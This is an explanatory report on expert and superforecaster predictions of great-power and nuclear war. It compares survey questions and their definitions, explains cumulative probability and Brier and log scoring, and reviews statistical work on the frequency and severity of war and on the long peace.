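# Expert predictions of great-power war: what they say, how they have fared, and how to judge them

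## What a prediction of great-power war says

A great-power war is a war in which the world's strongest states fight each other directly, rather than arming or backing someone else's army. The worst so far, the Second World War, killed about 66 million people, and no war since has matched that scale. Scholars, officials and, more recently, professional forecasters still try to predict whether another great-power war is coming and how bad it would be. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they are estimating different things.

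In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists. More than 40 percent of them expected another world war within ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). In 2024 Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on mostly short-range questions, how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. The median answer was 1 percent (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024).

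The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a world war need not go nuclear. Only 22 percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon in the same ten years, so at least 18 percent expected a world war without one. The nuclear question that produced the 1 percent figure also requires more than 10 million deaths, covers about 21 years instead of ten, and went to different people. The 1 percent is a probability, while the 40 percent is the share of respondents who expected a world war.

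The Atlantic Council had first asked about a world war a year earlier, in a yes-or-no question. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 percent of respondents said yes. We can't tell from the answers how likely the group thought a world war was. Suppose people say yes when they put the chance above one half, and no otherwise. If the 40 percent who said yes were all at 51 percent and everyone else was at zero, the group's average was about 20 percent. If those who said yes were certain and everyone else was at 49 percent, the average was about 69 percent. The median respondent did not say yes, and so could have held any figure up to one half, including the superforecasters' 1 percent.

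### Four questions that sound like one

No official list of great powers exists. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile for people choosing a career, lists the United States, China, Russia and India, but notes that one could argue for Japan, Brazil, Pakistan or several European states. This report defines a great power more loosely, as one of the few states whose military and economic strength lets it act far beyond its region. It defines a world war as a great-power war on several fronts. Some scholars use stricter definitions. The political scientist Jack Levy, for example, counts a "general war" only if at least two-thirds of the great powers take part and more than 1,000 people per million die in battle.

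Forecasting questions need more precise definitions than that, and these vary from question to question. The table compares the two opening questions with two from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with better records.

| Question | Who has to be involved | Deaths required | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| World war (Aylward and colleagues) | Great powers, on several fronts | None stated | Ten years |
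| World War III (Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours) | Countries with over 30% of world GDP or over half of world population | Over 10 million | Before 2050 |
| Next great-power war (Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours) | Any two of the ten largest military spenders | None, if they declare war or the media describe them as at war; otherwise 250 casualties and occupied territory | Open: the forecast is a date |
| Nuclear catastrophe (Williams and colleagues) | Anyone | Over 10 million from nuclear weapons, within five years | By 2045 |

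Some hypothetical wars show how much these definitions differ. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought deadly skirmishes on their disputed border in 2020 and 2021. A future clash there that caused 250 casualties and left one side holding the other's territory would count as a great-power war under only the third definition. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed 20 million people would count as a nuclear catastrophe but not as Metaculus's World War III, because the two countries together have only about a fifth of the world's population and a much smaller share of its GDP. A conventional war between the United States and China that was fought in several places at once and killed two million people would meet the Atlantic Council's definition but not Metaculus's, which requires ten million deaths.

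### Whether a third world war has already begun

Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022 when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Commentators began to argue about whether the two wars together made a third world war, and much of the disagreement was over what "world war" means.

In March, Jo Inge Bekkevold of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies used a strict definition of world war in Foreign Policy and called both conflicts "regional wars". Hvylya's *Foreign Policy lists four criteria for a world war* gives his four conditions, all of which must be met. All or most great powers must confront each other directly. The fighting must be global or cover at least two continents. The great powers must mobilise a considerable share of their armed forces and essential resources. The outcome must shift the balance of power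 between them. Only the two world wars, the Seven Years' War and a few others qualify. The Cold War does not, because the superpowers never fought each other directly.

Poast, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, took the other side in April, arguing in *A New Era of World War Has Arrived* that world war had returned. In an interview, At the Water’s Edge's *Are the wars in Ukraine and Iran separate conflicts*, he defined world war as several connected theatres in which major powers compete indirectly and decisions in one war shape the outcome of another. The United States gives Ukraine military intelligence, and analysts suspect Russia of sharing satellite intelligence and drone technology with Iran. Poast told the New York Times in November that the two powers "do everything but pull the triggers in each other's war", according to Palmer (2026) in *World War III Alarm Bells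 Ring on Trump’s Watch*. The newspaper itself judged that the world was still "far from" meeting the criteria for a world war.

The main question is whether heavy indirect involvement counts as fighting. A strict definition that counts only direct combat between great powers works better for forecasting, because such combat is easier to observe than "connected theatres". People who think the war has already begun disagree about when it started. *It's Already a World War* (Feffer, 2026) dates it to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *World War III isn't on the horizon. It has already begun* (2026) puts its beginnings around the fall of the Soviet Union, some thirty years earlier.

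History does give some support to the looser definition, though. The Lowy Institute's *Stop declaring World War III* argues against such declarations, but notes that the last world war had no single starting date either. It began in September 1939 for a European, June 1941 for a Soviet citizen, December 1941 for an American, and 1937 or even 1931 for many Chinese. Someone applying Bekkevold's test in 1938 would have correctly found only regional wars, about a year before war began in Europe. In *Has World War III Already Begun?*, Muggah (2026) finds no agreed definition of world war in international law or conflict research. He concludes that a third has not begun, but that the ways in which regional wars could feed one another are becoming more important.

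The 40 percent who said yes in late 2025 were right within six months by Poast's definition, but their forecast is still open by Bekkevold's. The Atlantic Council's phrase, "a multifront conflict among great powers," fits either definition because it doesn't specify whether the powers must fight each other directly. Metaculus's World War III question avoids this ambiguity by requiring 10 million deaths. The war in Ukraine has killed or wounded about a million people, by the estimate 80,000 Hours gives, so its death toll is far below that threshold.

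### Onset and severity

A question with a death threshold depends on a war's severity (how many people it kills) as well as its onset (whether and when it begins). The question about the ten largest military spenders is almost purely about onset. The World War III question covers both, so its probability is the chance that a sufficiently broad war starts, multiplied by the chance that such a war kills more than 10 million people. If those chances were 20 percent and 10 percent, the probability would be 2 percent, but two forecasters could agree on that figure while disagreeing about both chances.

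The 80,000 Hours profile gives about a 30 percent chance of a war before 2050 that kills at least 1,000 people in battle in a year and has at least one of the four countries it counts as great powers on each side. It describes World War III or widespread use of nuclear weapons as much less likely.

The likelihood and severity of war can also move in opposite directions. Suppose nuclear weapons make a great-power war ten times less likely and twenty times deadlier. Peace then lasts longer, but expected deaths per year double. The same profile describes this trade-off in general terms, and its author is unsure which effect is larger.

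Statistical studies of war mostly measure severity in battle deaths, which for the Second World War come to about 17 million. The figure of 66 million includes civilians. In this report, severity means battle deaths from here on unless otherwise noted.

### Adding up yearly risk

A probability of war means little without a period attached. Cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens at least once within a stated period. If the chance in each year is p, and the years are independent of one another, then the chance over T years is

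P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The formula finds the chance of at least one war by subtracting the chance of no war from 1. Over the past 500 years, about two great-power wars have broken out per century, which suggests a risk of 2 percent a year. The chance of no such war in one year is therefore 0.98. For two years it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96; for ten years it is 0.82; and for 80 years it is 0.20. So the chance of at least one war in 80 years is about 80 percent.

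People are bad at working out how a yearly risk accumulates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war. To find the chance over a century, some people add the yearly chances and get 100 percent, while others average them and get 1 percent. The correct figure is 63.4 percent. In the research the paper cites, the usual mistake is to underestimate how fast the risk grows.

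Running the formula backwards converts forecasts with different horizons into annual probabilities that can be compared. The superforecasters' 1 percent by 2045 comes to about 0.05 percent a year. Misreading the Atlantic Council's 40 percent as a probability would imply about 5 percent a year, and therefore a 66 percent chance of world war by 2045.

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification. The risk is generally thought to have been higher than average in October 1962, for example, during the Cuban missile crisis. If the risk changes over time, one can multiply together the chances of avoiding war in each year and subtract the result from 1. A decade at 4 percent a year followed by seventy years at 1 percent gives a cumulative probability of war of 67 percent.

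### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent if about one in ten of the events they gave that probability happened. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. Someone who had put the chance of great-power war at 2 percent every year for the past five centuries would have been well calibrated but would have given no warning before any of the wars.

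The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives war a 20 percent chance scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if peace holds and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if war comes.

The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The same 20 percent forecast of war scores 1.61 if war breaks out and 0.22 if it doesn't, since the forecast gave peace a probability of 0.8.

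The nuclear question shows how the two scores differ. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed gave a median forecast of 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for the superforecasters. The third row shows an invented forecaster who is even more confident.

| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
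| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1 percent chance gets almost the same Brier score as one who gave it 1 percent. Under the log score, the first forecaster's penalty is 50 percent larger, and a forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty. This makes the log score well suited to judging forecasts of catastrophes.

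Public warnings rarely come with a probability, so neither score applies to them, but we can count false alarms (warnings with no event) and misses (events with no warning). In a century with two great-power wars, a commentator who warned of war in twenty of the years and caught one of the two wars would have one hit, nineteen false alarms and one miss. A commentator who never warned would have no false alarms and two misses, and would be right in 98 years out of 100. Which record is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Tetlock and colleagues stress the harm of false alarms, arguing that expertise adds no predictive value if each hit comes with many of them.

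### Experts and superforecasters

All of these studies define experts by their credentials, but their requirements differ. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity, a measure they admit is crude. Williams and colleagues required five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years of such work and a graduate degree. The Atlantic Council's respondents are geostrategists and foresight practitioners from business, government, universities and nonprofits.

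Superforecasters are people who forecast more accurately than experts and intelligence analysts in the Good Judgment Project, or who showed equivalent skill afterwards. The project was a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015, backed by an American intelligence research agency. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for this skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. Their own question covers two decades and concerns an event that has never happened.

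## What surveys of experts say about the risk

Surveys ask experts different questions about war. The Atlantic Council asks whether a world war will happen. The United Nations asks officials, academics and business people when they expect a large-scale war to do widespread harm. Williams and colleagues asked nuclear experts and superforecasters how probable a war is. All the results are percentages, so it is easy to mistake one kind of answer for another.

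### The Atlantic Council's surveys

The Atlantic Council first asked about a world war in late 2024, in a survey of 357 people. Legit.ng's *350 Experts Predict What the World Will Look Like in 10 Years* reports that 40.5 percent said yes. The Atlantic Council asked again between 14 November and 5 December 2025, with 447 respondents. Aylward and colleagues report only that more than 40 percent said yes, but their breakdown by region allows a closer estimate. Citizens of the Global South, a loose term for countries outside the wealthy industrialised group, made up 18 percent of respondents, and 48 percent of them said yes, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. That comes to about 41 percent overall, so opinion barely changed in a year.

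Other answers moved a good deal more.

| Respondents who expected, within ten years | Survey published in January 2024 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world war | Not asked | 40% | About 41% |
| A Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| The use of a nuclear weapon | 37% | 48% | 22% |

In the latest round, 43 percent of those who expected a world war thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Another 25 percent named Eastern Europe and 13 percent the Middle East. Respondents in the Global South named the Middle East much more often (35 percent) than those elsewhere (8 percent). Less than three months after the survey closed, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Only one respondent named the Korean peninsula. Markus Garlauskas, a former American intelligence officer for North Korea, thinks the respondents underestimate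 the danger there.

The 40 percent figure probably understates how many respondents expected a great-power war of some kind. Aylward and colleagues report that in late 2024, 45 percent expected a direct military conflict between Russia and NATO, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Among those who expected a world war, the share was 69 percent, or about 28 percent of all respondents. The other 17 percent or so expected Russia and NATO to fight but did not expect a world war, so about 57 percent of respondents expected at least one of the two.

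The fall in expected nuclear use is harder to explain. Both rounds asked about use by any state or terrorist group within ten years, and Aylward and colleagues compare them directly. The difference is 26 percentage points. If these were random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7. Amy Woolf, a former nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, suggests that respondents may have become less worried about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The share expecting Russian use did fall, from 26 to 15 percent, but the share for North Korea fell further, from 24 to 10 percent, and the shares for terrorist groups and Israel more than halved. Only the share for the United States rose notably, from 5 to 8 percent.

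Woolf's explanation can't account for a drop across actors with so little in common. Some of the drop may come from a change in who answered, since at least 90 of the 447 respondents had not taken part the year before. A change in how the question was laid out could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the figure is a poor guide to how likely nuclear use is, because it went from 37 to 48 to 22 percent in two years.

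### Why "40 percent of experts" is not a 40 percent chance

In the late-2024 survey, 40.5 percent of the 357 respondents, or about 145 people, expected a world war. Legit.ng, a Nigerian news site, overstated this result when it reported that hundreds of experts believed a third world war "is inevitable". The survey question did not cover whether such a war could be prevented.

A more common mistake is to read the 40 percent as a probability, which would put the yearly risk at about 5 percent, more than twice the historical rate for great-power wars of any size. For example, suppose the Atlantic Council had asked about any great-power war, and every respondent believed that the historical rate of 2 percent a year still held. Each would put the chance over ten years at 18 percent and answer no, so the survey would report that 0 percent of experts expected a war. If they all believed the risk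 was 6 percent a year, the ten-year chance would be 46 percent and the reported figure would still be 0 percent. At 7 percent a year, the ten-year chance passes one half and the reported figure becomes 100 percent.

Answers to similar questions confirm that the share of experts who expect a conflict can differ widely from the probability experts give it. In the spring of 2024, the median nuclear expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and a 5 percent chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO. If the yearly risk is constant, those forecasts come to about 40 percent and 9 percent over ten years. Later that year, 65 percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan within ten years, and 45 percent expected a direct conflict between Russia and NATO. The share is about one and a half times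 the probability for Taiwan, but five times for Russia and NATO. The groups and question wording differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no fixed rule converts a share of experts into a probability.

Some experts give a probability. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat, put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 percent in the summer of 2024, and warned that the danger would be greatest in the next one to three years. If his estimate covers three years, it amounts to 7 to 11 percent a year, at least three times the historical rate. His figure is one person's judgement, but unlike the 40 percent, it is an estimate of how likely the war is.

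### The United Nations survey

For its second *Global Risk Report*, published on 15 September 2026, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. The report's summary says that 36 percent of respondents expect large-scale war within one year. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), allAfrica's republication of an article by the UN's news service, words this more carefully. It says that 36 percent think such a war could affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and that 76 percent expect this within seven years.

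A war can affect much of humanity without being a great-power war, or even a new war. In the first edition, the United Nations (2024) asked when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity, and respondents could answer that it was already happening. If the 2026 question was similar, someone who expected the wars in Ukraine and Iran to raise food and fuel prices around the world could reasonably have answered "within a year".

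The answers would be extreme if they were read as probabilities. A 36 percent risk every year would make a large-scale war 96 percent likely within seven years. The 2024 edition also left out people who answered "don't know", which raises the percentages. If the UN did the same in 2026, and a fifth of respondents didn't know, only 29 percent of everyone surveyed expected the effects within a year.

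The change since 2024 is more informative than the level. Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of risks by imminence, more than any other risk, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). In the ranking by importance, where war was already tenth, respondents still put inaction on climate change first, contrary to the headline on allAfrica's article. Worry about war extends beyond the West. Large-scale war and geopolitical tension are now among the top ten risks in all seven regions the survey covers, and among the top five in six of them, compared with only one region two years earlier.

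### Probabilities of a nuclear catastrophe

Williams and colleagues asked much more of their respondents. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining the forecasts. The researchers paid experts and superforecasters an average of $525 each. They also gave a shorter version to 401 members of the American public. The main question was how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045.

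| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

The experts disagreed with one another more than the two groups' medians suggest. A quarter of them gave 1 percent or less, as low as the typical superforecaster's estimate, while another quarter gave 18.5 percent or more. Williams and colleagues use the median because a few extreme answers can't move it much, but for the same reason it reveals little about the most worried experts' estimates. The quartiles alone imply that the experts' mean estimate was at least 6 percent, and it was probably well above that.

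Participants with high forecasts pointed to tension and conflict between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, new military technology and the weakening of arms control agreements. They also worried that disinformation or a misunderstanding could escalate a crisis. Those with low forecasts replied that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that most leaders are rational and want to avoid catastrophe, and that the threat of mutual destruction deters them even during a war. They also thought better safety mechanisms had made accidental use less likely.

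Some participants gave a low forecast for a different reason. They thought that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at major cities. Someone who accepts this could still think a smaller nuclear attack is quite likely.

It isn't clear why the experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the two groups' views on how robust deterrence is, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, whether nuclear energy helps weapons to spread, or whether the world should aim for total disarmament. With only 41 superforecasters, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign that the groups held opposite views on deterrence.

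### Where a nuclear catastrophe might start

The researchers also asked which conflict would most likely be the cause if a catastrophe happened. Based on their expertise, each expert chose one of four conflicts to answer detailed questions about. For each conflict, the table compares the probabilities given by the experts who chose it with those given by the other experts.

| Conflict | Median among experts who chose it | Median among other experts |
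|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% (56 experts) | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% (15 experts) | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% (27 experts) | 15% |
| China and the United States | 15% (12 experts) | 10% |

In three of the four cases, people who chose a conflict thought it more dangerous than their colleagues did, though the difference was statistically significant only for Korea. They may know more about it, or they may overrate the subject they work on. On average, participants rated Russia and NATO as the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly. Participants could also choose Israel and Iran, or some other conflict.

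Much of the 5 percent is therefore not about great-power war. The medians in the table for the two pairings that clearly involve great powers on both sides, Russia with NATO and China with the United States, add up to 30 to 40 percent of the risk. Multiplied by the median forecast of 5 percent, that gives a 1.5 to 2 percent chance of a great-power nuclear catastrophe by 2045, or at most about 0.1 percent a year. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but the result is about a twentieth of the historical rate of great-power war. Some of that difference must come from the threshold of 10 million deaths and the requirement that nuclear weapons cause them.

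Participants also said how their forecasts would change if they learned that certain events had happened by 2030. The median expert's estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would triple to 15 percent if Russia and NATO had a violent conflict, and roughly double to 10 percent if China invaded Taiwan. It would rise by half if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, which the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of happening by 2030. A North Korean nuclear test or a summit between adversaries would not change the median forecast.

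These figures reflect what an event would reveal as well as what it would cause. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, would be evidence of how aggressive China's leaders were, and a forecaster could raise the estimate for that reason alone. Some of the answers were also inconsistent. Of the 151 participants, 50 gave at least one forecast that contradicted their other answers or their own explanation, such as saying that the risk would fall if an event happened and also fall if it didn't. The researchers dropped these forecasts, which made up less than 5 percent of the total.

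For policies, by contrast, Williams and colleagues asked only about causal effects. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent, and that the risk would fall by 20 percent if each of these states reviewed how an accidental or mistaken launch could happen. The median expert expected six policies together, including a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, to halve the risk. Superforecasters were less hopeful about the individual policies but expected the six together to cut the risk by 42 percent. Both groups doubted that governments would act. The median expert gave the communications network and the reviews each a 15 percent chance of happening, rising to 25 and 30 percent respectively with $500 million of funding to promote them.

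In 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked 50 national security experts how likely a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War was. Williams and colleagues report the result inconsistently. Their text gives a median of 5 percent over 25 years, or about 0.2 percent a year, while their table gives a median of 6.8 percent by 2030, which they convert to 0.45 percent a year. One figure might be an average mislabelled as a median, but that wouldn't explain the different end dates. Either yearly rate is close to what the experts surveyed in 2024 gave, but the PS21 question set a far higher death toll, about 80 million by the count Williams and colleagues use. The PS21 panel was therefore probably more pessimistic.

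Other surveys, from 1997, 2005 and 2022, produced median estimates ranging from about 0.05 to 2.2 percent a year. The highest comes from the 2005 Lugar survey, which asked about any nuclear attack. The lowest comes from superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who were asked about the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Who answered, and when

None of these groups is a random sample of experts, because there is no complete list of experts to draw from. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 people and also advertised through professional organisations. Of the 239 who registered, 171 had enough experience, and 110 finished the first survey. To get a range of opinions, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. This doesn't remove every bias, because people who think nuclear war is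 likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it and to spend a day answering questions about it.

Nationality may matter even more. The citizenship table in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) lists 231 Americans among the 447 respondents, along with two citizens of Taiwan, one of China and none of Russia. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), 195 of the 357 respondents were American, one was Russian and none was Chinese. So these surveys include almost nobody from Russia or China, the two countries that respondents most often imagine the West fighting. The nuclear survey has about as many experts from South Asia as from the United States, but very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

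The respondents also differ in age and sex. Roughly three-quarters of the Atlantic Council's latest respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50. Among the nuclear experts, 69 percent were men and the most common age group was 20 to 34. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council found that women were more pessimistic than men about the world's future, so a group with more women might have given more pessimistic answers.

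Answers can also go out of date quickly. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, the nuclear experts gave Iran a 25 percent chance of acquiring a bomb. The latest Atlantic Council survey closed before the war of 2026. Repeating a survey every year, as the Atlantic Council does, can show that opinion has changed, but not whether the new opinion is more accurate or just reflects the latest headlines.

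Vague wording causes misunderstanding even when the facts are fresh. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. They also recall that in 1961 the American military chiefs put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at 30 percent, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. More specific questions help somewhat. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, asks experts every year about particular conflicts instead of a world war in general. In its latest survey, they assessed the likelihood of thirty scenarios.

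Polls of the public have the same problem. In February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 34 percent of American adults told YouGov that a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely. In a Statista poll two years later, the figure was 67 percent. In Russia, 71 percent of people surveyed in late 2023 said there was a threat of a military conflict involving nuclear weapons, but people who thought the threat was very small could also have said this.

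When Williams and colleagues asked members of the American public for a number, the median was 10 percent, and three-quarters gave 35 percent or less. That median is twice the experts' and ten times the superforecasters', but much lower than one would expect given that 67 percent of people in the other survey called nuclear war likely. Part of the gap comes from the death threshold, because a nuclear war could kill fewer than 10 million people. The samples also differ, since Williams and colleagues recruited theirs through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world affairs. Some of the gap probably comes from the words "fairly likely", which people may use for a chance well below one half.

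## What the statistics of past wars say

Besides surveying opinions, forecasters can estimate the risk by counting past wars, an approach they call the outside view. They pick a class of similar events, find how often such events have happened, and assume the rate will continue. This requires no theory of why wars start and no judgement of today's leaders, but the result depends heavily on which wars they count.

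Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours profile uses a historical rate of two great-power wars per century, or 2 percent a year. He takes it from *Only the Dead* (2019) by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who relied partly on Jack Levy's list of ten "general wars" in 500 years. Levy's strict definition leaves out smaller great-power wars such as the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, so the 2 percent is closer to a base rate for world wars than for great-power wars of every size, which have been more common.

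### Richardson's two regularities

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, drove an ambulance in the First World War and later pioneered the statistical study of war. In the wars of 1820 to 1945 he saw two regularities, one in when wars start and one in how large they become. Wars start roughly at random, as if the chance of a new one were the same every year. Under this pattern, which statisticians call a Poisson process, a long peace does not make a war overdue. The sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x raised to a negative power:

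Pr(x) ∝ x^−α

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on the Correlates of War, a standard dataset of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The dataset lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, or one every 1.91 years on average. Their timing and sizes differ from Richardson's patterns by no more than chance could explain, although the power law fits only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For those wars, Clauset estimates α at 1.53. The chance that a war reaches size x is then proportional to x^−0.53, so raising the size threshold tenfold makes wars that reach it only about 3.4 times rarer.

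Battle deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large wars account for much of the total. The median war in the dataset killed about 8,000 people in battle, while the mean is about 334,000. The Second World War, with almost 17 million, accounts for just over half of all battle deaths in the 95 wars. Without it, the mean falls to about 160,000.

Clauset illustrates the pattern by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants had died out.

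### A simulated history of war

Clauset used Richardson's patterns to find out how often a world with constant risk would produce something like the long peace. He kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 historical sizes, so the same size could come up several times or not at all. This gave him one alternative history in which the odds of a large war never change. He repeated this many times and counted the large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which is the top quarter of the historical list.

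| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap | Simulated histories with a stretch at least this extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years | Not tested |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 11% |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 62% |

Most of the simulated histories contain a stretch as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939, even though the risk of war in them is constant. Clauset concludes that the long peace is not evidence that this risk has changed. He can't rule out a change either, and estimates that the peace would have to last about another century to settle the question.

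The 62 percent figure is for a peaceful stretch that could fall anywhere in the 180 years. The chance would be lower if someone had picked the period after the Second World War in advance. The Correlates of War lists 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, we would expect nine or ten large ones, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 6 percent. But people picked the period afterwards. They start counting in 1945 because the deadliest war on record had just ended, and almost any period looks calm after that. A fair figure therefore lies somewhere between 6 and 62 percent.

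The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A hand calculation gives nearly the same result. One of the 95 historical wars was this large, so each new war has a 1 in 95 chance of matching it. With about 52 new wars per century, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (94/95)^52, or about 42 percent.

The fitted power law, which draws on all 51 of the larger wars, gives about 37 percent. That is close to the earlier estimate, which looks fragile because it depends on a single event. Both calculations assume that the risk of very large wars has stayed the same since 1823, which believers in the long peace deny.

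### Whether great-power war has become less likely

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the long peace its name in 1986 and offered several explanations, including nuclear deterrence. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that war between developed countries was becoming obsolete, like duelling and slavery before it, because people had come to see war as repulsive and futile. He thought nuclear weapons made little difference. Others attribute the peace to trade, democracy or international institutions.

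The evidence for these causes is uneven. Democracies have almost never fought each other, but that can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't fight. Nuclear deterrence fits that case much better, but it doesn't always prevent war. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

*Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* finds no effect of trade on war. It repeats an earlier analysis by Chen but counts wars instead of militarised disputes, a category that includes clashes far short of war. Chen had found fewer disputes between countries with trade ties. Wars are so rare that a real effect would be hard to detect, but the result weakens the case that trade explains the long peace by making war more expensive.

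The most prominent defender of a decline is the psychologist Steven Pinker, author of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He and Braumoeller both use Levy's data and reach very different conclusions. At Braumoeller's rate of 2 percent a year, 80 years without a great-power war had about a 20 percent chance, which is too high to show that anything has changed. Pinker puts the chance of seeing at most one great-power war in the 65 years after 1945 at one in a thousand. (The possible exception is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other.)

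Pinker's result implies a past rate of about 14 great-power wars per century, seven times Braumoeller's. This is most likely because Pinker counts every war between great powers, while Braumoeller counts only general wars. If so, both can be right, because luck could easily explain why there has been no third world war but is a poor explanation for the near-absence of smaller great-power wars. However, Pinker's rate relies on the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the great powers were monarchies that had little in common with today's great powers.

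In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and added some mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts arrive at random, the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is about 52 percent. When each death toll is scaled to today's world population, the average gap is 35 years and the chance is about 18 percent. Neither figure is low enough to demonstrate a decline. For the years since 1500, where the records are better, they found no trend in how often large conflicts begin.

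In their abstract, they describe these results as at odds with the long peace, but in the paper they concede that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change, which is more accurate. Their list also mixes civil wars, wars between minor states and great-power wars, so it could hide a real change among the great powers. Clauset similarly suggests that, in his own data, more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may have offset the peace in Europe.

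In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an article by Taleb, Pinker says that the number of wars is not the only evidence. He writes that since 1945 countries had almost stopped conquering territory from one another. Developed countries had also cut back conscription, spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and stopped seriously considering war with one another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes decades earlier, he argues, so they weren't explanations invented after a lucky streak.

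Pinker also denies having predicted that the peace will last. Pinker (2012) writes that nobody responsible can be certain of that, and that any probability is a statement of subjective confidence. Some of his evidence is now weaker. Russia has been trying to conquer territory in Ukraine since 2022, and several European countries have brought back conscription.

Because great-power wars are rare, Braumoeller also counted smaller clashes. He measured how often countries exchanged fire, relative to the number of pairs of countries in a position to fight. By this measure the Cold War was more violent than any period since the early nineteenth century except the world wars, though the rate fell after it ended.

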